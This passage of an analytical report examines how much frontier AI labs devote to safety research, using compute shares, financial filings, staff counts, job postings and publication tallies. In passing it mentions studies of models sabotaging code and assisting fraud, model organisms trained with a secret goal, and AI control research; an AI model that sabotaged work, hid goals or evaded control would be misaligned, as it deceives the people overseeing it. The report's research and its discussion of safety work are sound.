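|---|---|---|
| Kind of figure | Promise | Measurement |
| Work that counts | Aligning superintelligent systems (later, all safety work) | Safety work, except work that helps capability equally |
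| Share of what | All computing power secured by July 2023 | Computing power used for AI research and development |
| Period | Four years | One week |

The denominators make the biggest difference. Imagine a lab that has 100 units of computing power, and uses 60 to serve customers and 40 for research. If 6% of the research computing goes to safety, that is 2.4 units. Now suppose the lab has grown 9.5-fold since it made a pledge like OpenAI's, which is how much OpenAI grew between 2023 and 2025. It had 10.5 units then, and 20% of those is 2.1 units. With these numbers, the lab that keeps its 20% promise does slightly less safety computing than the lab that reports 6%. (The split between customers and research is invented, and a different one would change the result.)

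Figures from several labs would be comparable only if the labs agreed on definitions and somebody checked the figures. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power between AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. The auditors would check that the computing they can see follows the claimed split and that the company has no other computing hidden from them. Without the second check, a lab could report a large safety share for half its chips and leave out the other half.

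Definitions are also a problem because people need them for different purposes. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the computing that companies use to make AI more capable. Companies under such a limit would have a reason to relabel capability work as safety work, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much as capability than too little. They are also less concerned about how the definition classifies work that uses few chips. Their approach is reasonable for slowing AI down, but using it to measure safety research would undercount that research and provide very little information about theoretical work.

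### What Anthropic's accounts allow

Anthropic's filing to sell shares doesn't seem to give a dollar figure for safety spending, though it was the best chance yet of finding one because a company that sells shares has to describe its costs. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* describes a draft that Reuters reviewed in September 2026. In the draft, Anthropic calls its safety work "resource-intensive" and the returns unclear, and says it must divide limited funds among computing power, expensive talent and safety.

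Anthropic has nearly $132 billion in hand, and its supply of chips appears to be a tighter limit than money. In The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), Anthropic says it has consistently worked in conditions where "customer demand exceeds available compute". It spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing contracts, which cost significantly more than its long ones. Anthropic also manages its chips as a single pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Safety experiments therefore compete with paying customers for the same chips.

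Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of the sales it would lose by moving chips from customers to safety research, which is the tradeoff behind the crowding-out argument. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17 billion and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, or about $1.70 of revenue for each dollar of computing. Some of that computing went to research, so the part that served customers must have brought in more than $1.70 per dollar. If extra customers pay about as well as existing ones, moving $100 million worth of chips from customers to safety experiments would give up at least $170 million in sales. However, Anthropic could take the chips from capability research instead and lose no sales straight away.

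Anthropic's revenue and computing costs limit what it can spend on safety. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports from the filing that Anthropic had $4.59 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $7.3 billion on computing and infrastructure, about 1.6 times its revenue. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue of $33.24 billion exceeded its computing costs of $18.8 billion.

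These costs cover both research and serving customers, but the 6% applies only to research, and the figure for how Anthropic divides its computing between the two is missing. For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training. Anthropic may well devote a smaller share to research in 2026, since it has many more customers now.

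Treating all of the computing as research gives a ceiling of about $1.1 billion for the first nine months of 2026, which is 6% of $18.8 billion. The ceiling for the sample week alone requires the fewest assumptions and is about $45 million, if the quarter's costs were spread evenly across its weeks. Applying the same 6% to 2025 gives at most $440 million, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the share was the same then.

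Salaries and other costs are harder to estimate. Anthropic's operating costs for the nine months, excluding computing, were $15.7 billion. They include pay in shares, sales staff and at least $2 billion in accounting charges for matching employees' donations. The table below gives low and high guesses for total safety spending over those nine months.

| | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Part of computing used for research | 25% | 100% |
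| Safety share of research computing | 6% | 6% |
| Safety computing | $0.3 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Safety share of all other costs | 2% | 12% |
| Safety staff and other costs | $0.3 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Total | $0.6 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Total as a share of revenue | 1.8% | 9% |

The 6% is Anthropic's own number, and the table assumes that it held for all nine months and that an hour on a chip costs the same whoever uses it. The 25%, 2% and 12% are guesses. Like Anthropic's figure, the table leaves out computing that helps safety and capability equally, so a broader definition would raise the totals. The fivefold range is too wide to be a good estimate, but this evidence still rules out claiming that Anthropic spends a fifth of its revenue on safety research or that the spending is trivial.

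Spending on safety has almost certainly grown enormously. Even the low guess for safety computing alone is more than twice the $124 million that Anthropic raised to fund the whole company in 2021. Commercial revenue, or investors' expectation of it, paid for that growth. Whether safety kept its share of spending is a separate question, and comparing safety spending with revenue is a poor way to answer it. If safety had received exactly 6% of all computing throughout, its computing costs would have fallen from 9.5% of revenue in 2025 to 3.4% in the first nine months of 2026, only because sales grew faster than computing costs. A critic could call that drop neglect even though the lab's priorities hadn't changed.

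### Money for outside researchers

Labs also fund outside safety research, but their direct grants have been small. In December 2023 OpenAI, in partnership with Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, offered $10 million for research on aligning superhuman systems, including $150,000 fellowships for graduate students. Two months earlier, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had announced a fund of just over $10 million for safety research, partly financed by philanthropists. For its fellowship programme, Anthropic initially planned to pay 10 to 15 researchers $2,100 a week for six months, or less than $1 million in total stipends.

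These sums matter to an academic group funded by grants of a few hundred thousand dollars, but they are tiny compared with the labs' other spending. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $10 million on computing about every two and a quarter hours, on average.

Much larger sums could come from ownership stakes in the companies. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its Foundation committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", meaning technical ways to limit the harm from AI. It didn't say how it would divide the money or how fast it would spend it. If 1% went to safety research, that would be $250 million, or 25 times the 2023 grant programme. The Foundation's money comes from its stake in the business, so in this case commercial success could pay for safety research on a scale that donations to the original non-profit never reached.

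Similarly, Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that 5% of Anthropic's shares will go to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. At share prices after the flotation, that stake was worth about $49 billion at the November low and $81 billion at the December high. Its value changed by over $30 billion in a few weeks, so the fund's budget would depend closely on the company's fortunes. The fund's name doesn't commit it to safety research either. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures the company against five goals, which include solving the technical problems of AI safety but also strengthening democracy and spreading prosperity. A fund with the same goals could spend most of its money on things other than safety. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also committed $200 million to studying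 AI's effects on economies and society with governments. That research is useful, but most of it probably won't help anyone build a safer model.

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and staff have pledged shares that the company matches. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching, 200 times the size of OpenAI's 2023 grant programme. The donations can go to any kind of charity, so the accounts don't show how much will reach safety researchers.

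Pledging shares to charity also gives employees influence inside Anthropic. According to thezvi, employees receive a special class of shares, which carries votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged. This could favour people who joined for the mission over people who joined for the money. But it doesn't make the donated money independent of Anthropic. An outside group that investigates Anthropic's failures while funded by donated Anthropic shares would have a reason to be gentle, because a scandal could shrink its budget.

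The size of these gifts is now part of the debate over what sort of company Anthropic is. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, listed the company's huge internal spending on speeding up AI research among his reasons for doubt. Dario Amodei replied with a list of costly choices, including the 5% gift, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that those choices had a substantial cost. According to Mint, Anthropic had committed by November to $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. The gift's December value is about 9% of that total. The contracts set a fixed schedule for buying computing, with about half the spending due before the end of 2030. The gift has no such schedule, and the fund will have to sell or borrow against its shares before it can use them to pay for experiments.

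## Staff counts and job postings

Staff counts could reveal safety research that uses little of a lab's computing budget. The labs don't publish how many safety researchers they employ, so outsiders have tried to estimate the number from online profiles, research output and job advertisements. These methods count different groups of people and give very different answers.

### Olson's count

Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) reported a count of safety staff by Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, after the labs declined to give her their own numbers. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. According to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the firm found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon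 Musk's xAI. Glass.ai estimated that the four labs had more than 11,000 employees in total, so the safety share was at most 3.4%.

Glass.ai used a broad definition. It counted people who align models with human values, people who keep models secure, and people who stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis, which is largely product safety work. It also counted safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, who report flaws for a reward and often don't work for the company. Some of the 373 people it counted may therefore not be among the 11,000.

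The method also misses people. Many lab employees have the title "member of technical staff", and Glass.ai tried to include those who worked on safety, but a web search can't identify them if their profiles don't mention their projects. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, and again declined to supply better ones. Anthropic said that it spreads safety work across all its key teams, and that the figure of 119 for its safety staff "materially understates" the true number. It may well be right, but a company with very few dedicated safety staff could make the same claim.

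That 119 is the only figure for a single company in Olson's column, and it leaves 254 people for the other three. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous summary of the column, gives about 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. This would leave roughly 50 for Google DeepMind, but the summary doesn't explain where its extra figures come from, so they are not much better than rumour. The number at xAI is probably very small, at least. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a non-profit and a panel of experts grade AI companies, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. (xAI didn't answer the institute's survey or Olson's emails, so its silence may explain part of the missing evidence.)

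Anthropic's percentage can be estimated from its share filing. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. It would have had about 4,000 in March 2026 if it added the same number of staff each month, or about 3,100 if it grew by the same percentage each month. The 119 would be 3% to 4% of the company.

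Many of the others worked in sales, finance or recruitment. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* cites an Anthropic study in which technical employees made up 56% of the company's staff in 2026, down from 61% a year earlier. A group of 119 people would be about 5% to 7% of the technical staff. That is close to safety's 6% share of Anthropic's research computing, but the two figures measure different things and could easily agree by chance.

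In July 2026, Anthropic said that it employs hundreds of people dedicated to safety, according to Axios' *Help wanted*. Two hundred people would have been 4% to 5% of its staff at the time, and 900 would have been about a fifth.

### Counting from research output

A September 2025 tally of the whole AI safety field gave much lower numbers for the labs: 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one.

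Its compiler read the labs' research agendas and publications and estimated how many full-time people worked on them. The tally was meant to cover only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. It is much closer to a count of safety researchers than Glass.ai's is, because counting from research agendas and publications excludes staff who enforce bans on abusive accounts.

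However, inferring staff counts from publications misses unpublished projects. Suppose 40 people at a lab publish all their work one year and only half of it the next. An outsider might conclude that 20 of them had left. Commercial labs have reasons to publish less than they used to, so this method could make a lab's safety team appear to shrink when it was only publishing less.

Readers of the tally objected that the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind looked surprisingly small. The compiler agreed that they might be too low, since both labs were growing fast and could have many people who work on safety only some of the time.

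Different definitions could account for the whole difference between the two counts of Anthropic's safety staff, 40 and then 119 six months later, so the counts do not establish that its safety staff tripled. The definitions also affect the labs' apparent share of the field. The tally included about 620 technical safety researchers worldwide, of whom 85, or 14%, worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. If Glass.ai's 373 replaced those 85, the labs would employ 41% of the field. That share is probably too high for research, since Glass.ai's count includes product safety staff. But the tally leaves out many academics who study safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and including them would lower both percentages.

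### Whether safety teams kept up

No one seems to have counted staff at the same labs twice, a few years apart and by the same method, which would be needed to test whether safety teams have grown as fast as the rest of their labs.

The field as a whole has grown. The same compiler estimated 300 technical safety researchers in 2022 and roughly 600 in 2025. Some of that growth may come from a more thorough search, and the newer list includes one organisation, Apart Research, twice. Most of the people on the newer list work outside the frontier labs.

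The number of people doing safety work at Anthropic has almost certainly risen since the start of 2023. The whole company had 85 employees then and 300 later that year, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. Even if all 85 had worked on safety, Glass.ai found more people doing so in 2026. It counted 119, which Anthropic considers an undercount, although some of them may do work that isn't research.

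The share has very probably fallen. At 3% to 4%, only about three of those 85 people would have worked on safety, which is hard to believe of a company that had raised its money for safety research and had no product yet. If Anthropic's own figure of "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000 people, the share in July 2026 was at most about 23%, equivalent to 20 people in a company of 85. In that case, the share has fallen if more than 20 of Anthropic's early employees did safety work.

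OpenAI's record looks worse, though there is less evidence. The company doubled in size during 2023, from 375 employees in February to 770. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the staff who had focused on AGI safety had left. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) recommended that OpenAI rebuild its lost safety team capacity. This evidence mainly concerns long-term risks from very capable systems. OpenAI could have hired many people for other safety work in the meantime, and it told Olson that its safety teams were large and growing.

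Headcounts may also be becoming a poorer measure of effort. According to Financial Express, by August 2026 AI agents in Anthropic's research organisations were working 19 hours for every hour that people worked. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a researcher's, and nobody has a good way to convert between them. But safety got a larger share of the agents' computing than of Anthropic's total research computing, so a count of people could understate how much safety work the company now does.

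### What the labs advertise for

Job postings are public, which makes them easier to count than staff. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the positions that the leading labs had open in early March 2026. Their study for Epoch AI gives these shares of all open roles:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related roles, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
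| Sales and related roles, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Research roles, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Sales had become the largest category at both companies. Much of the growth was in technical jobs that help customers use AI in their businesses, which rose from 5% to 11% of openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI.

Denain and Hutcheson counted 21 OpenAI job openings related to the company's own computer chips and put them at 3% of the total. OpenAI therefore had roughly 700 openings, including about 50 in research and nearly 200 in sales, based on their percentages.

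Postings show which jobs a company wants to fill, so they don't establish that OpenAI had, or would soon have, four times as many salespeople as researchers. As Denain and Hutcheson point out, one advertisement for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none. A company that already employs 500 researchers may advertise only a handful of research jobs while it builds a sales force from almost nothing. The rise in sales postings also need not have displaced research postings, because jobs outside both categories made up 57% of the openings at Anthropic and 65% at OpenAI.

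Records of Anthropic's staff suggest a smaller shift away from technical roles than its job postings do. The technical share of its workforce fell by five percentage points in a year. If total staff grew about 2.7-fold that year, the average annual rate between the end of 2024 and September 2026, technical staff grew about 2.5-fold and other staff about threefold.

None of these figures count safety research separately. Denain and Hutcheson don't give safety its own category, so a 12% share for research could include many safety jobs or hardly any. Most research at a frontier lab aims to make models more capable, and Anthropic's openings in March included several for building simulated tasks to train models in new skills.

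*Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, covers jobs that the charity thinks could help reduce the risks from AI. It posted an average of 105 a month in 2024, up from 63 in 2023, and non-profits offered more of them than companies did. In the year to early 2025, it found fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI and more at Google DeepMind. The drop at OpenAI is consistent with the staff departures there, but it is weak evidence because the charity's staff decide which jobs are relevant and say they have surely made some mistakes. They have also become better at finding jobs, which would make the overall growth look larger than it was. Senior jobs are probably missing, since employers often fill them without advertising.

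It should be possible to build a better monthly series of safety jobs from the daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, which Epoch updated on 25 November 2026. The difficulty is deciding which postings to count. OpenAI wants its *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals and Environments*, for example, to work across research, product and safety and to care about "product impact". A search for the word "safety" would also pick up jobs that are about safety but involve no research. In August 2026, OpenAI was advertising for people to explain its safety work to the public, according to Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety*.

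### Specialists in weapons and biology

Some safety hiring grows because models become more capable. A lab doesn't need a nuclear weapons expert until its model could help somebody build a weapon. In July 2026 Axios found 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse of its models in areas including chemicals and explosives, nuclear weapons, cybercrime and financial scams. Most of the jobs paid in the middle to upper $200,000s. OpenAI offered a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks.

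These salaries are good evidence that the labs take misuse seriously, but many of the jobs aren't research. Anthropic advertised for an "Enforcement Analyst" to protect against radiological and nuclear harms. The title suggests that the job is more about closing suspicious accounts than studying how people disguise dangerous questions. But Anthropic says it hires such experts to stress-test systems before release as well as to strengthen its defences, so a single job may include both enforcement and research.

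Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, has a clearer claim to be doing research. In the job advertisement *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, Heaton distinguishes between engineers who build and run the evaluations required by the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and scientists who research biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI autonomy. The scientists are clearly safety researchers. So is an engineer who designs a new evaluation, though repeating an established test on every new model is closer to quality control.

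Commercialization directly creates the enforcement jobs. A lab that never released its models would still want to know whether they could help make a pathogen, but it would have no customer accounts to police. If Anthropic hired one new person for each of its 32 openings, and Glass.ai counted them all, Glass.ai's figure for the company's safety staff would rise by 27%, but the number of safety researchers might rise by far less.

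## Counts of published safety research

Published papers are better evidence of research than job titles, because someone with a safety title may only close abusive accounts and publish nothing. If commerce helps safety research, the labs should have published more of it as they grew. Several people have counted the papers, and they disagree about which lab publishes the most and whether Anthropic's record is getting better or worse. Much of the disagreement comes from how they counted.

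### Choices that change the count

Counts of safety research depend heavily on how the compiler defines safety. The Future of Life Institute includes research that is "plausibly helpful for averting large-scale risks" and leaves out papers on hallucinations (false statements that models make with confidence). *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) also counts work on bias, privacy and regulation. It would include a study of racial bias in hiring software, but the institute probably would not.

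The share of Anthropic's posts that count as safety research depends on which topics are included. In May 2026, Anthropic's website listed 170 posts for six of its teams. The interpretability team and the team that tests models for dangerous capabilities had written 73 of them, or 43%. Counting the 25 posts on societal impacts as safety research would raise the share to 58%, and adding the 26 on economics would raise it to 73%.

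Counts also depend on how the compiler credits papers that lab employees write with outside researchers. If two of a paper's ten authors work at a lab, the lab could get credit for the whole paper, a fifth of it or none. Strauss and colleagues found 383 safety papers from five companies when they counted each paper in full, but 255 when they credited the companies only for their own authors. Stein-Perlman's *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* mostly omits collaborations with outside researchers, a choice he called "pretty bad".

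Counts also depend on which sources are searched. AI researchers publish in conference proceedings, as preprints and on company blogs, and no index covers everything. The large research database that Strauss and colleagues used had no Anthropic papers, so they collected those from the company's website. Coding errors can also affect counts. Delaney and colleagues (2024) had to correct their count in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* because a fault in their code had left out relevant papers.

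These choices all affect the number of safety papers. To calculate a safety share, the compiler must also choose a denominator, usually the lab's total publications, and this causes the most problems.

### Finke's count of posts and papers

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) compares the safety share of publications at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's blog since 2021, and 233 papers from DeepMind's publication index, which starts in 2023. All three sets end in 2025.

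He then gave only the titles to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated how likely each item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. An item counted as safety research if its estimated probability of being about safety was above 50%. Titles can be a poor guide to an item's subject. For example, Anthropic's safety research includes "Putting up Bumpers" and "Activation Oracles", titles that don't make the subject obvious to an outsider.

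Finke fitted a curve to each lab's results to see how safety's share of publications changed. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. He called Anthropic's decline "very robust" and the biggest surprise in the data. In his view, Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from around 2023, and people who judged Anthropic and OpenAI only on their recent output might rank them equally.

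He presented the shares as curves and gave no yearly percentages. The margins of error for the three labs overlap or nearly overlap, so his ranking of them is uncertain. The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying one post would move an average year's share by about 17 percentage points.

The most damaging objection came from a reader, who pointed out that much of Anthropic's safety research appears only on a separate website, the *Alignment Science Blog*, which Finke's program hadn't searched. The reader had Claude list 15 examples, including a joint evaluation exercise with OpenAI and several studies of whether models' written reasoning can be trusted. Anthropic was still using the site in July 2026, when it published case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

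Leaving out this site could have produced the decline as well as lowering the overall share. Many of the missing posts deal with subjects that researchers took up only recently, so most of them probably belong to the last two years of the data. Suppose Anthropic's main blog had 30 posts in 2025 and 12 of them were about safety, a share of 40%. Adding 15 safety posts from the other site would bring the share to 27 out of 45, or 60%. (The 30 and the 12 are invented.)

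DeepMind's total includes many scientific papers that have little to do with its Gemini models, and each one lowers the safety share. If 35 of the 233 papers were about safety, for example, the share would be 15%. If 100 of the others were about natural science and Finke had excluded them, it would be 26%. Neither figure would be a good measure of how DeepMind divides its work on frontier models.

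Finke acknowledged most of these weaknesses. He warned that a paper in DeepMind's index is different from a post on a company's front page, and that OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for posts than Anthropic does. He suggested using preprints next time and giving more weight to papers with more authors. After the objection about Anthropic's second site, he agreed that he would probably need to make a new version, and he released the model's classifications so that others could check them. His page still gave the original numbers in June 2026, and no corrected version seems to have appeared since.

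The finding about OpenAI is the best supported, provided it is taken to mean only that safety makes up a larger share of what the company features on its blog than it used to. The rise at DeepMind is too small to support much of a conclusion. Anthropic's decline may be real for its main blog, but it can't be used as evidence about the company's research because the count leaves out another site.

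### What the labs don't publish

Even a search of every website would miss much of the research needed to calculate safety's share of the labs' work. Labs rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, because rivals could copy it. They have less reason to hide most safety research, and publishing it can improve a lab's reputation. Finke had expected successful capabilities results to come out eventually, perhaps after about six months. One of his critics replied that the labs hardly ever release them, and that only data from inside the labs could settle the question.

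The table below shows what this does to an imaginary lab with 100 research projects, 10 of them on safety. Its true safety share is 10% in every row, and only its publishing habits change.

| What the lab does | Safety projects published | Other projects published | Safety share of publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 47% |
| Becomes more secretive about capabilities | 8 of 10 | 4 of 90 | 67% |
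| Lets product teams publish more | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 31% |
| Withholds half of the safety results it used to publish | 4 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 31% |

The published share is much too high in every row, and it can rise or fall by a third or more without any change in the research. The last two rows are the most troubling because a lab whose product teams have started writing about their work ends up with the same share as a lab that has begun to suppress safety results, although only the suppression should worry a critic of commercialization.

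Each of Finke's trends could have arisen this way. He himself suggested that Anthropic's capability teams, such as the one behind its programming tool Claude Code, might simply have become more vocal. OpenAI's share could have risen because the company became more secretive about its other work. Strauss and colleagues found that published research on generative AI fell between 2023 and 2024 at several institutions, most steeply at DeepMind, so safety could have become a larger part of DeepMind's output even if it published no more safety papers than before.

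Anthropic's computing figure suggests that publication counts greatly overstate safety's share of its research. Safety work used about 6% of the company's research computing in one week of July 2026, while two safety teams alone had written 43% of the posts on its list two months earlier. Safety research needs fewer chips, which explains some of the gap, but the posts are still a very misleading guide to Anthropic's priorities.

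### Safety papers at the big conferences

The total number of papers is much easier to establish for academic conferences, which publish every paper they accept. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three largest machine learning conferences. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers they accepted from 2019 on as AI safety, reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

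| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The big jump came in 2024, when the number of safety papers nearly quadrupled while the conferences as a whole grew by about a third. Researchers probably wrote many of those papers in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Popular chatbots may have drawn academics into safety research by making the subject seem urgent and giving them something to test. If so, commercialization helped the field in a way that counts of the labs' own papers would not show. But the timing would be much the same if researchers were reacting to more capable models rather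 than to products, so the table doesn't show which explanation is right.

The exact share also depends on how safety research is defined. Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers, and some of that research aims only to understand models better. Excluding interpretability would lower the overall safety share from 4.2% to 3.0%. The compilers also admit that some of the papers may be only loosely relevant to realistic dangers. They wanted to score each paper's relevance to the worst risks but found that language models were bad at judging it. The share probably still rose substantially, but part of the measured 25-fold increase could be due to fashion if recent authors are more likely to mention safety in their abstracts for that reason.

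Most of the growth came from outside the established safety field. The compilers searched the papers' full text for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, which also includes the frontier labs. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text they could retrieve had one. Papers without a link accounted for 800 of the 945-paper increase between those two years, or 85%.

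The compilers describe the share of linked papers as "slightly shrinking", which seems too mild. They found links in about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers. Excluding 2026 leaves about 450 of 1,350, so the share fell from a third in 2019 to 2025 to 16% in 2026. They estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would only raise the 2026 share to about 17%.

The number of papers from each lab depends strongly on how one assigns credit. The compilers credited 42 safety papers mainly to Google DeepMind, putting it third behind MATS (48), a programme that trains new safety researchers, and Mila (46), an AI institute in Quebec. Counting every paper with at least one affiliated author gives DeepMind 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

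Two of the compilers' rules widen this gap. A company gets primary credit only if its own people lead the paper, so a single DeepMind researcher among university authors doesn't count. But a training programme gets the credit even if it appears only in the acknowledgements. Researchers from all three labs supervise projects at MATS, according to the Future of Life Institute. A paper from such a project can depend heavily on a lab employee's ideas and still count as a MATS paper. The compilers also say they were deliberately lenient in giving primary credit to organisations that aren't companies, which helped Mila.

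Counting leaders is the better test of what a lab chooses to fund, and counting any affiliation is the better test of how much its staff contribute to the field. Even the generous method gives the three labs a small part of the total. Their counts add up to 232, or 10% of all the safety papers, and the true figure is lower if some papers have authors from more than one lab. (Correcting for missed affiliations would push it up to about 11%.)

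However, conference counts are an especially poor measure of Anthropic's safety research because they leave out preprints, reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety research appears. The compilers found only five conference papers on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw so that researchers can study it. Hubinger's plan to give Claude a secret goal was research of this kind. The compilers found only nine conference papers on AI control, which means keeping a model from doing damage even if it tries to. Anthropic publishes work on both topics on its alignment site.

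### Yearly counts for the three labs

The tracker's published summary gives only total counts of the labs' papers for the whole period. The best yearly series comes from the Future of Life Institute, which took over Stein-Perlman's list and extended it to 31 May 2026. The series has no figures for 2022, so it provides no baseline from before the chatbot boom.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
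|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| All three | 22 | 34 | 38 | 20 | 114 |

Anthropic ranks first in the institute's list and last in the conference count. The list includes research that never went to a conference and mostly leaves out collaborations, which make up much of DeepMind's conference papers. Neither ranking is wrong, so someone arguing that a particular lab leads the field can choose the one that supports their claim.

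The three labs together published 73% more safety research in 2025 than in 2023. If they kept up the pace of early 2026 for the whole year, they would publish 48 papers, more than double the 2023 figure. This is evidence that commercialization did not make the labs stop publishing safety research. But from 2023 to 2025, the number of safety papers at the big conferences grew more than sevenfold. The counting methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but the labs' output almost certainly grew more slowly than the field's.

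Anthropic's safety publications nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, so if their share of its posts did fall, as Finke found, its posts on other topics must have grown even faster. DeepMind's safety papers dropped from 13 to 9 while Finke found a slight rise in their share, which would fit a lab that was publishing less overall.

Small changes in these figures don't mean much. DeepMind's fall from 11 papers to 9 could come from two projects finishing in January instead of December. Stein-Perlman says his decisions about what to include were somewhat inconsistent. The institute's staff took over partway through 2025, so part of any change around then may come from a different idea of what counts. The list also treats a short technical note and a year-long experiment as one item each.

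Stein-Perlman argues that a smaller lab deserves more credit for publishing the same amount, but he found the labs' size too hard to measure. Total staff numbers allow a rough adjustment for size. Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and published 7 safety papers that year, or about 8 per 100 employees. It started 2025 with about 940 employees and published 20 papers, or about 2 per 100. OpenAI's rate rose for a time, from 0.5 per 100 employees in 2023 to 1.6 in 2024. Anthropic's drop doesn't mean that its researchers became less productive, because many of the people it hired were in sales and other jobs that don't produce papers. The drop does fit the evidence from staff counts that safety research has grown at Anthropic while becoming a smaller part of the company.

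Dividing by the number of safety researchers would be fairer, but the September 2025 count of those researchers relied partly on publications, so the counting method itself would make papers per researcher fairly similar everywhere.

A measure of quality would help more than any of these adjustments. Stein-Perlman planned to have safety researchers score every paper on his list, so that one important result could outweigh several minor ones. He dropped the plan, largely because he expected difficulty finding willing scorers.

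## What the published research covers, and what is held back

Counting papers doesn't show what they are about. If product competition steers the labs' choices, most of their safety papers should deal with problems whose solutions also improve products.

### The record up to mid-2024

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams found 80 safety papers published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from January 2022 to July 2024, and assigned each to a single topic. They included only technical research on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse.

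Human feedback, which includes RLHF and its successors, accounted for 31 papers (39%). Interpretability had 19 (24%), robustness to unusual or hostile inputs had 10, and tests for dangerous properties had 9. Those four topics made up 86% of the papers. Only one paper (1%) was about model organisms, the deliberately flawed models that researchers build for study. No papers were about AI control or multi-agent safety, which deals with the risks of AI systems interacting with each other.

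The zeros make the neglect look worse than it was. DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI agents cooperate, but the search rules excluded it. Anthropic alone wrote roughly two thirds of the interpretability papers counted.

Labs don't publish everything, so Delaney and colleagues also considered what a company would gain from working on each topic. They looked at three incentives:

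- **Reputation:** the work may attract customers and talented staff, or prevent a scandal.
- **Regulation:** it may help the company comply with current or future rules.
- **Usefulness:** it may make the company's AI systems better products.

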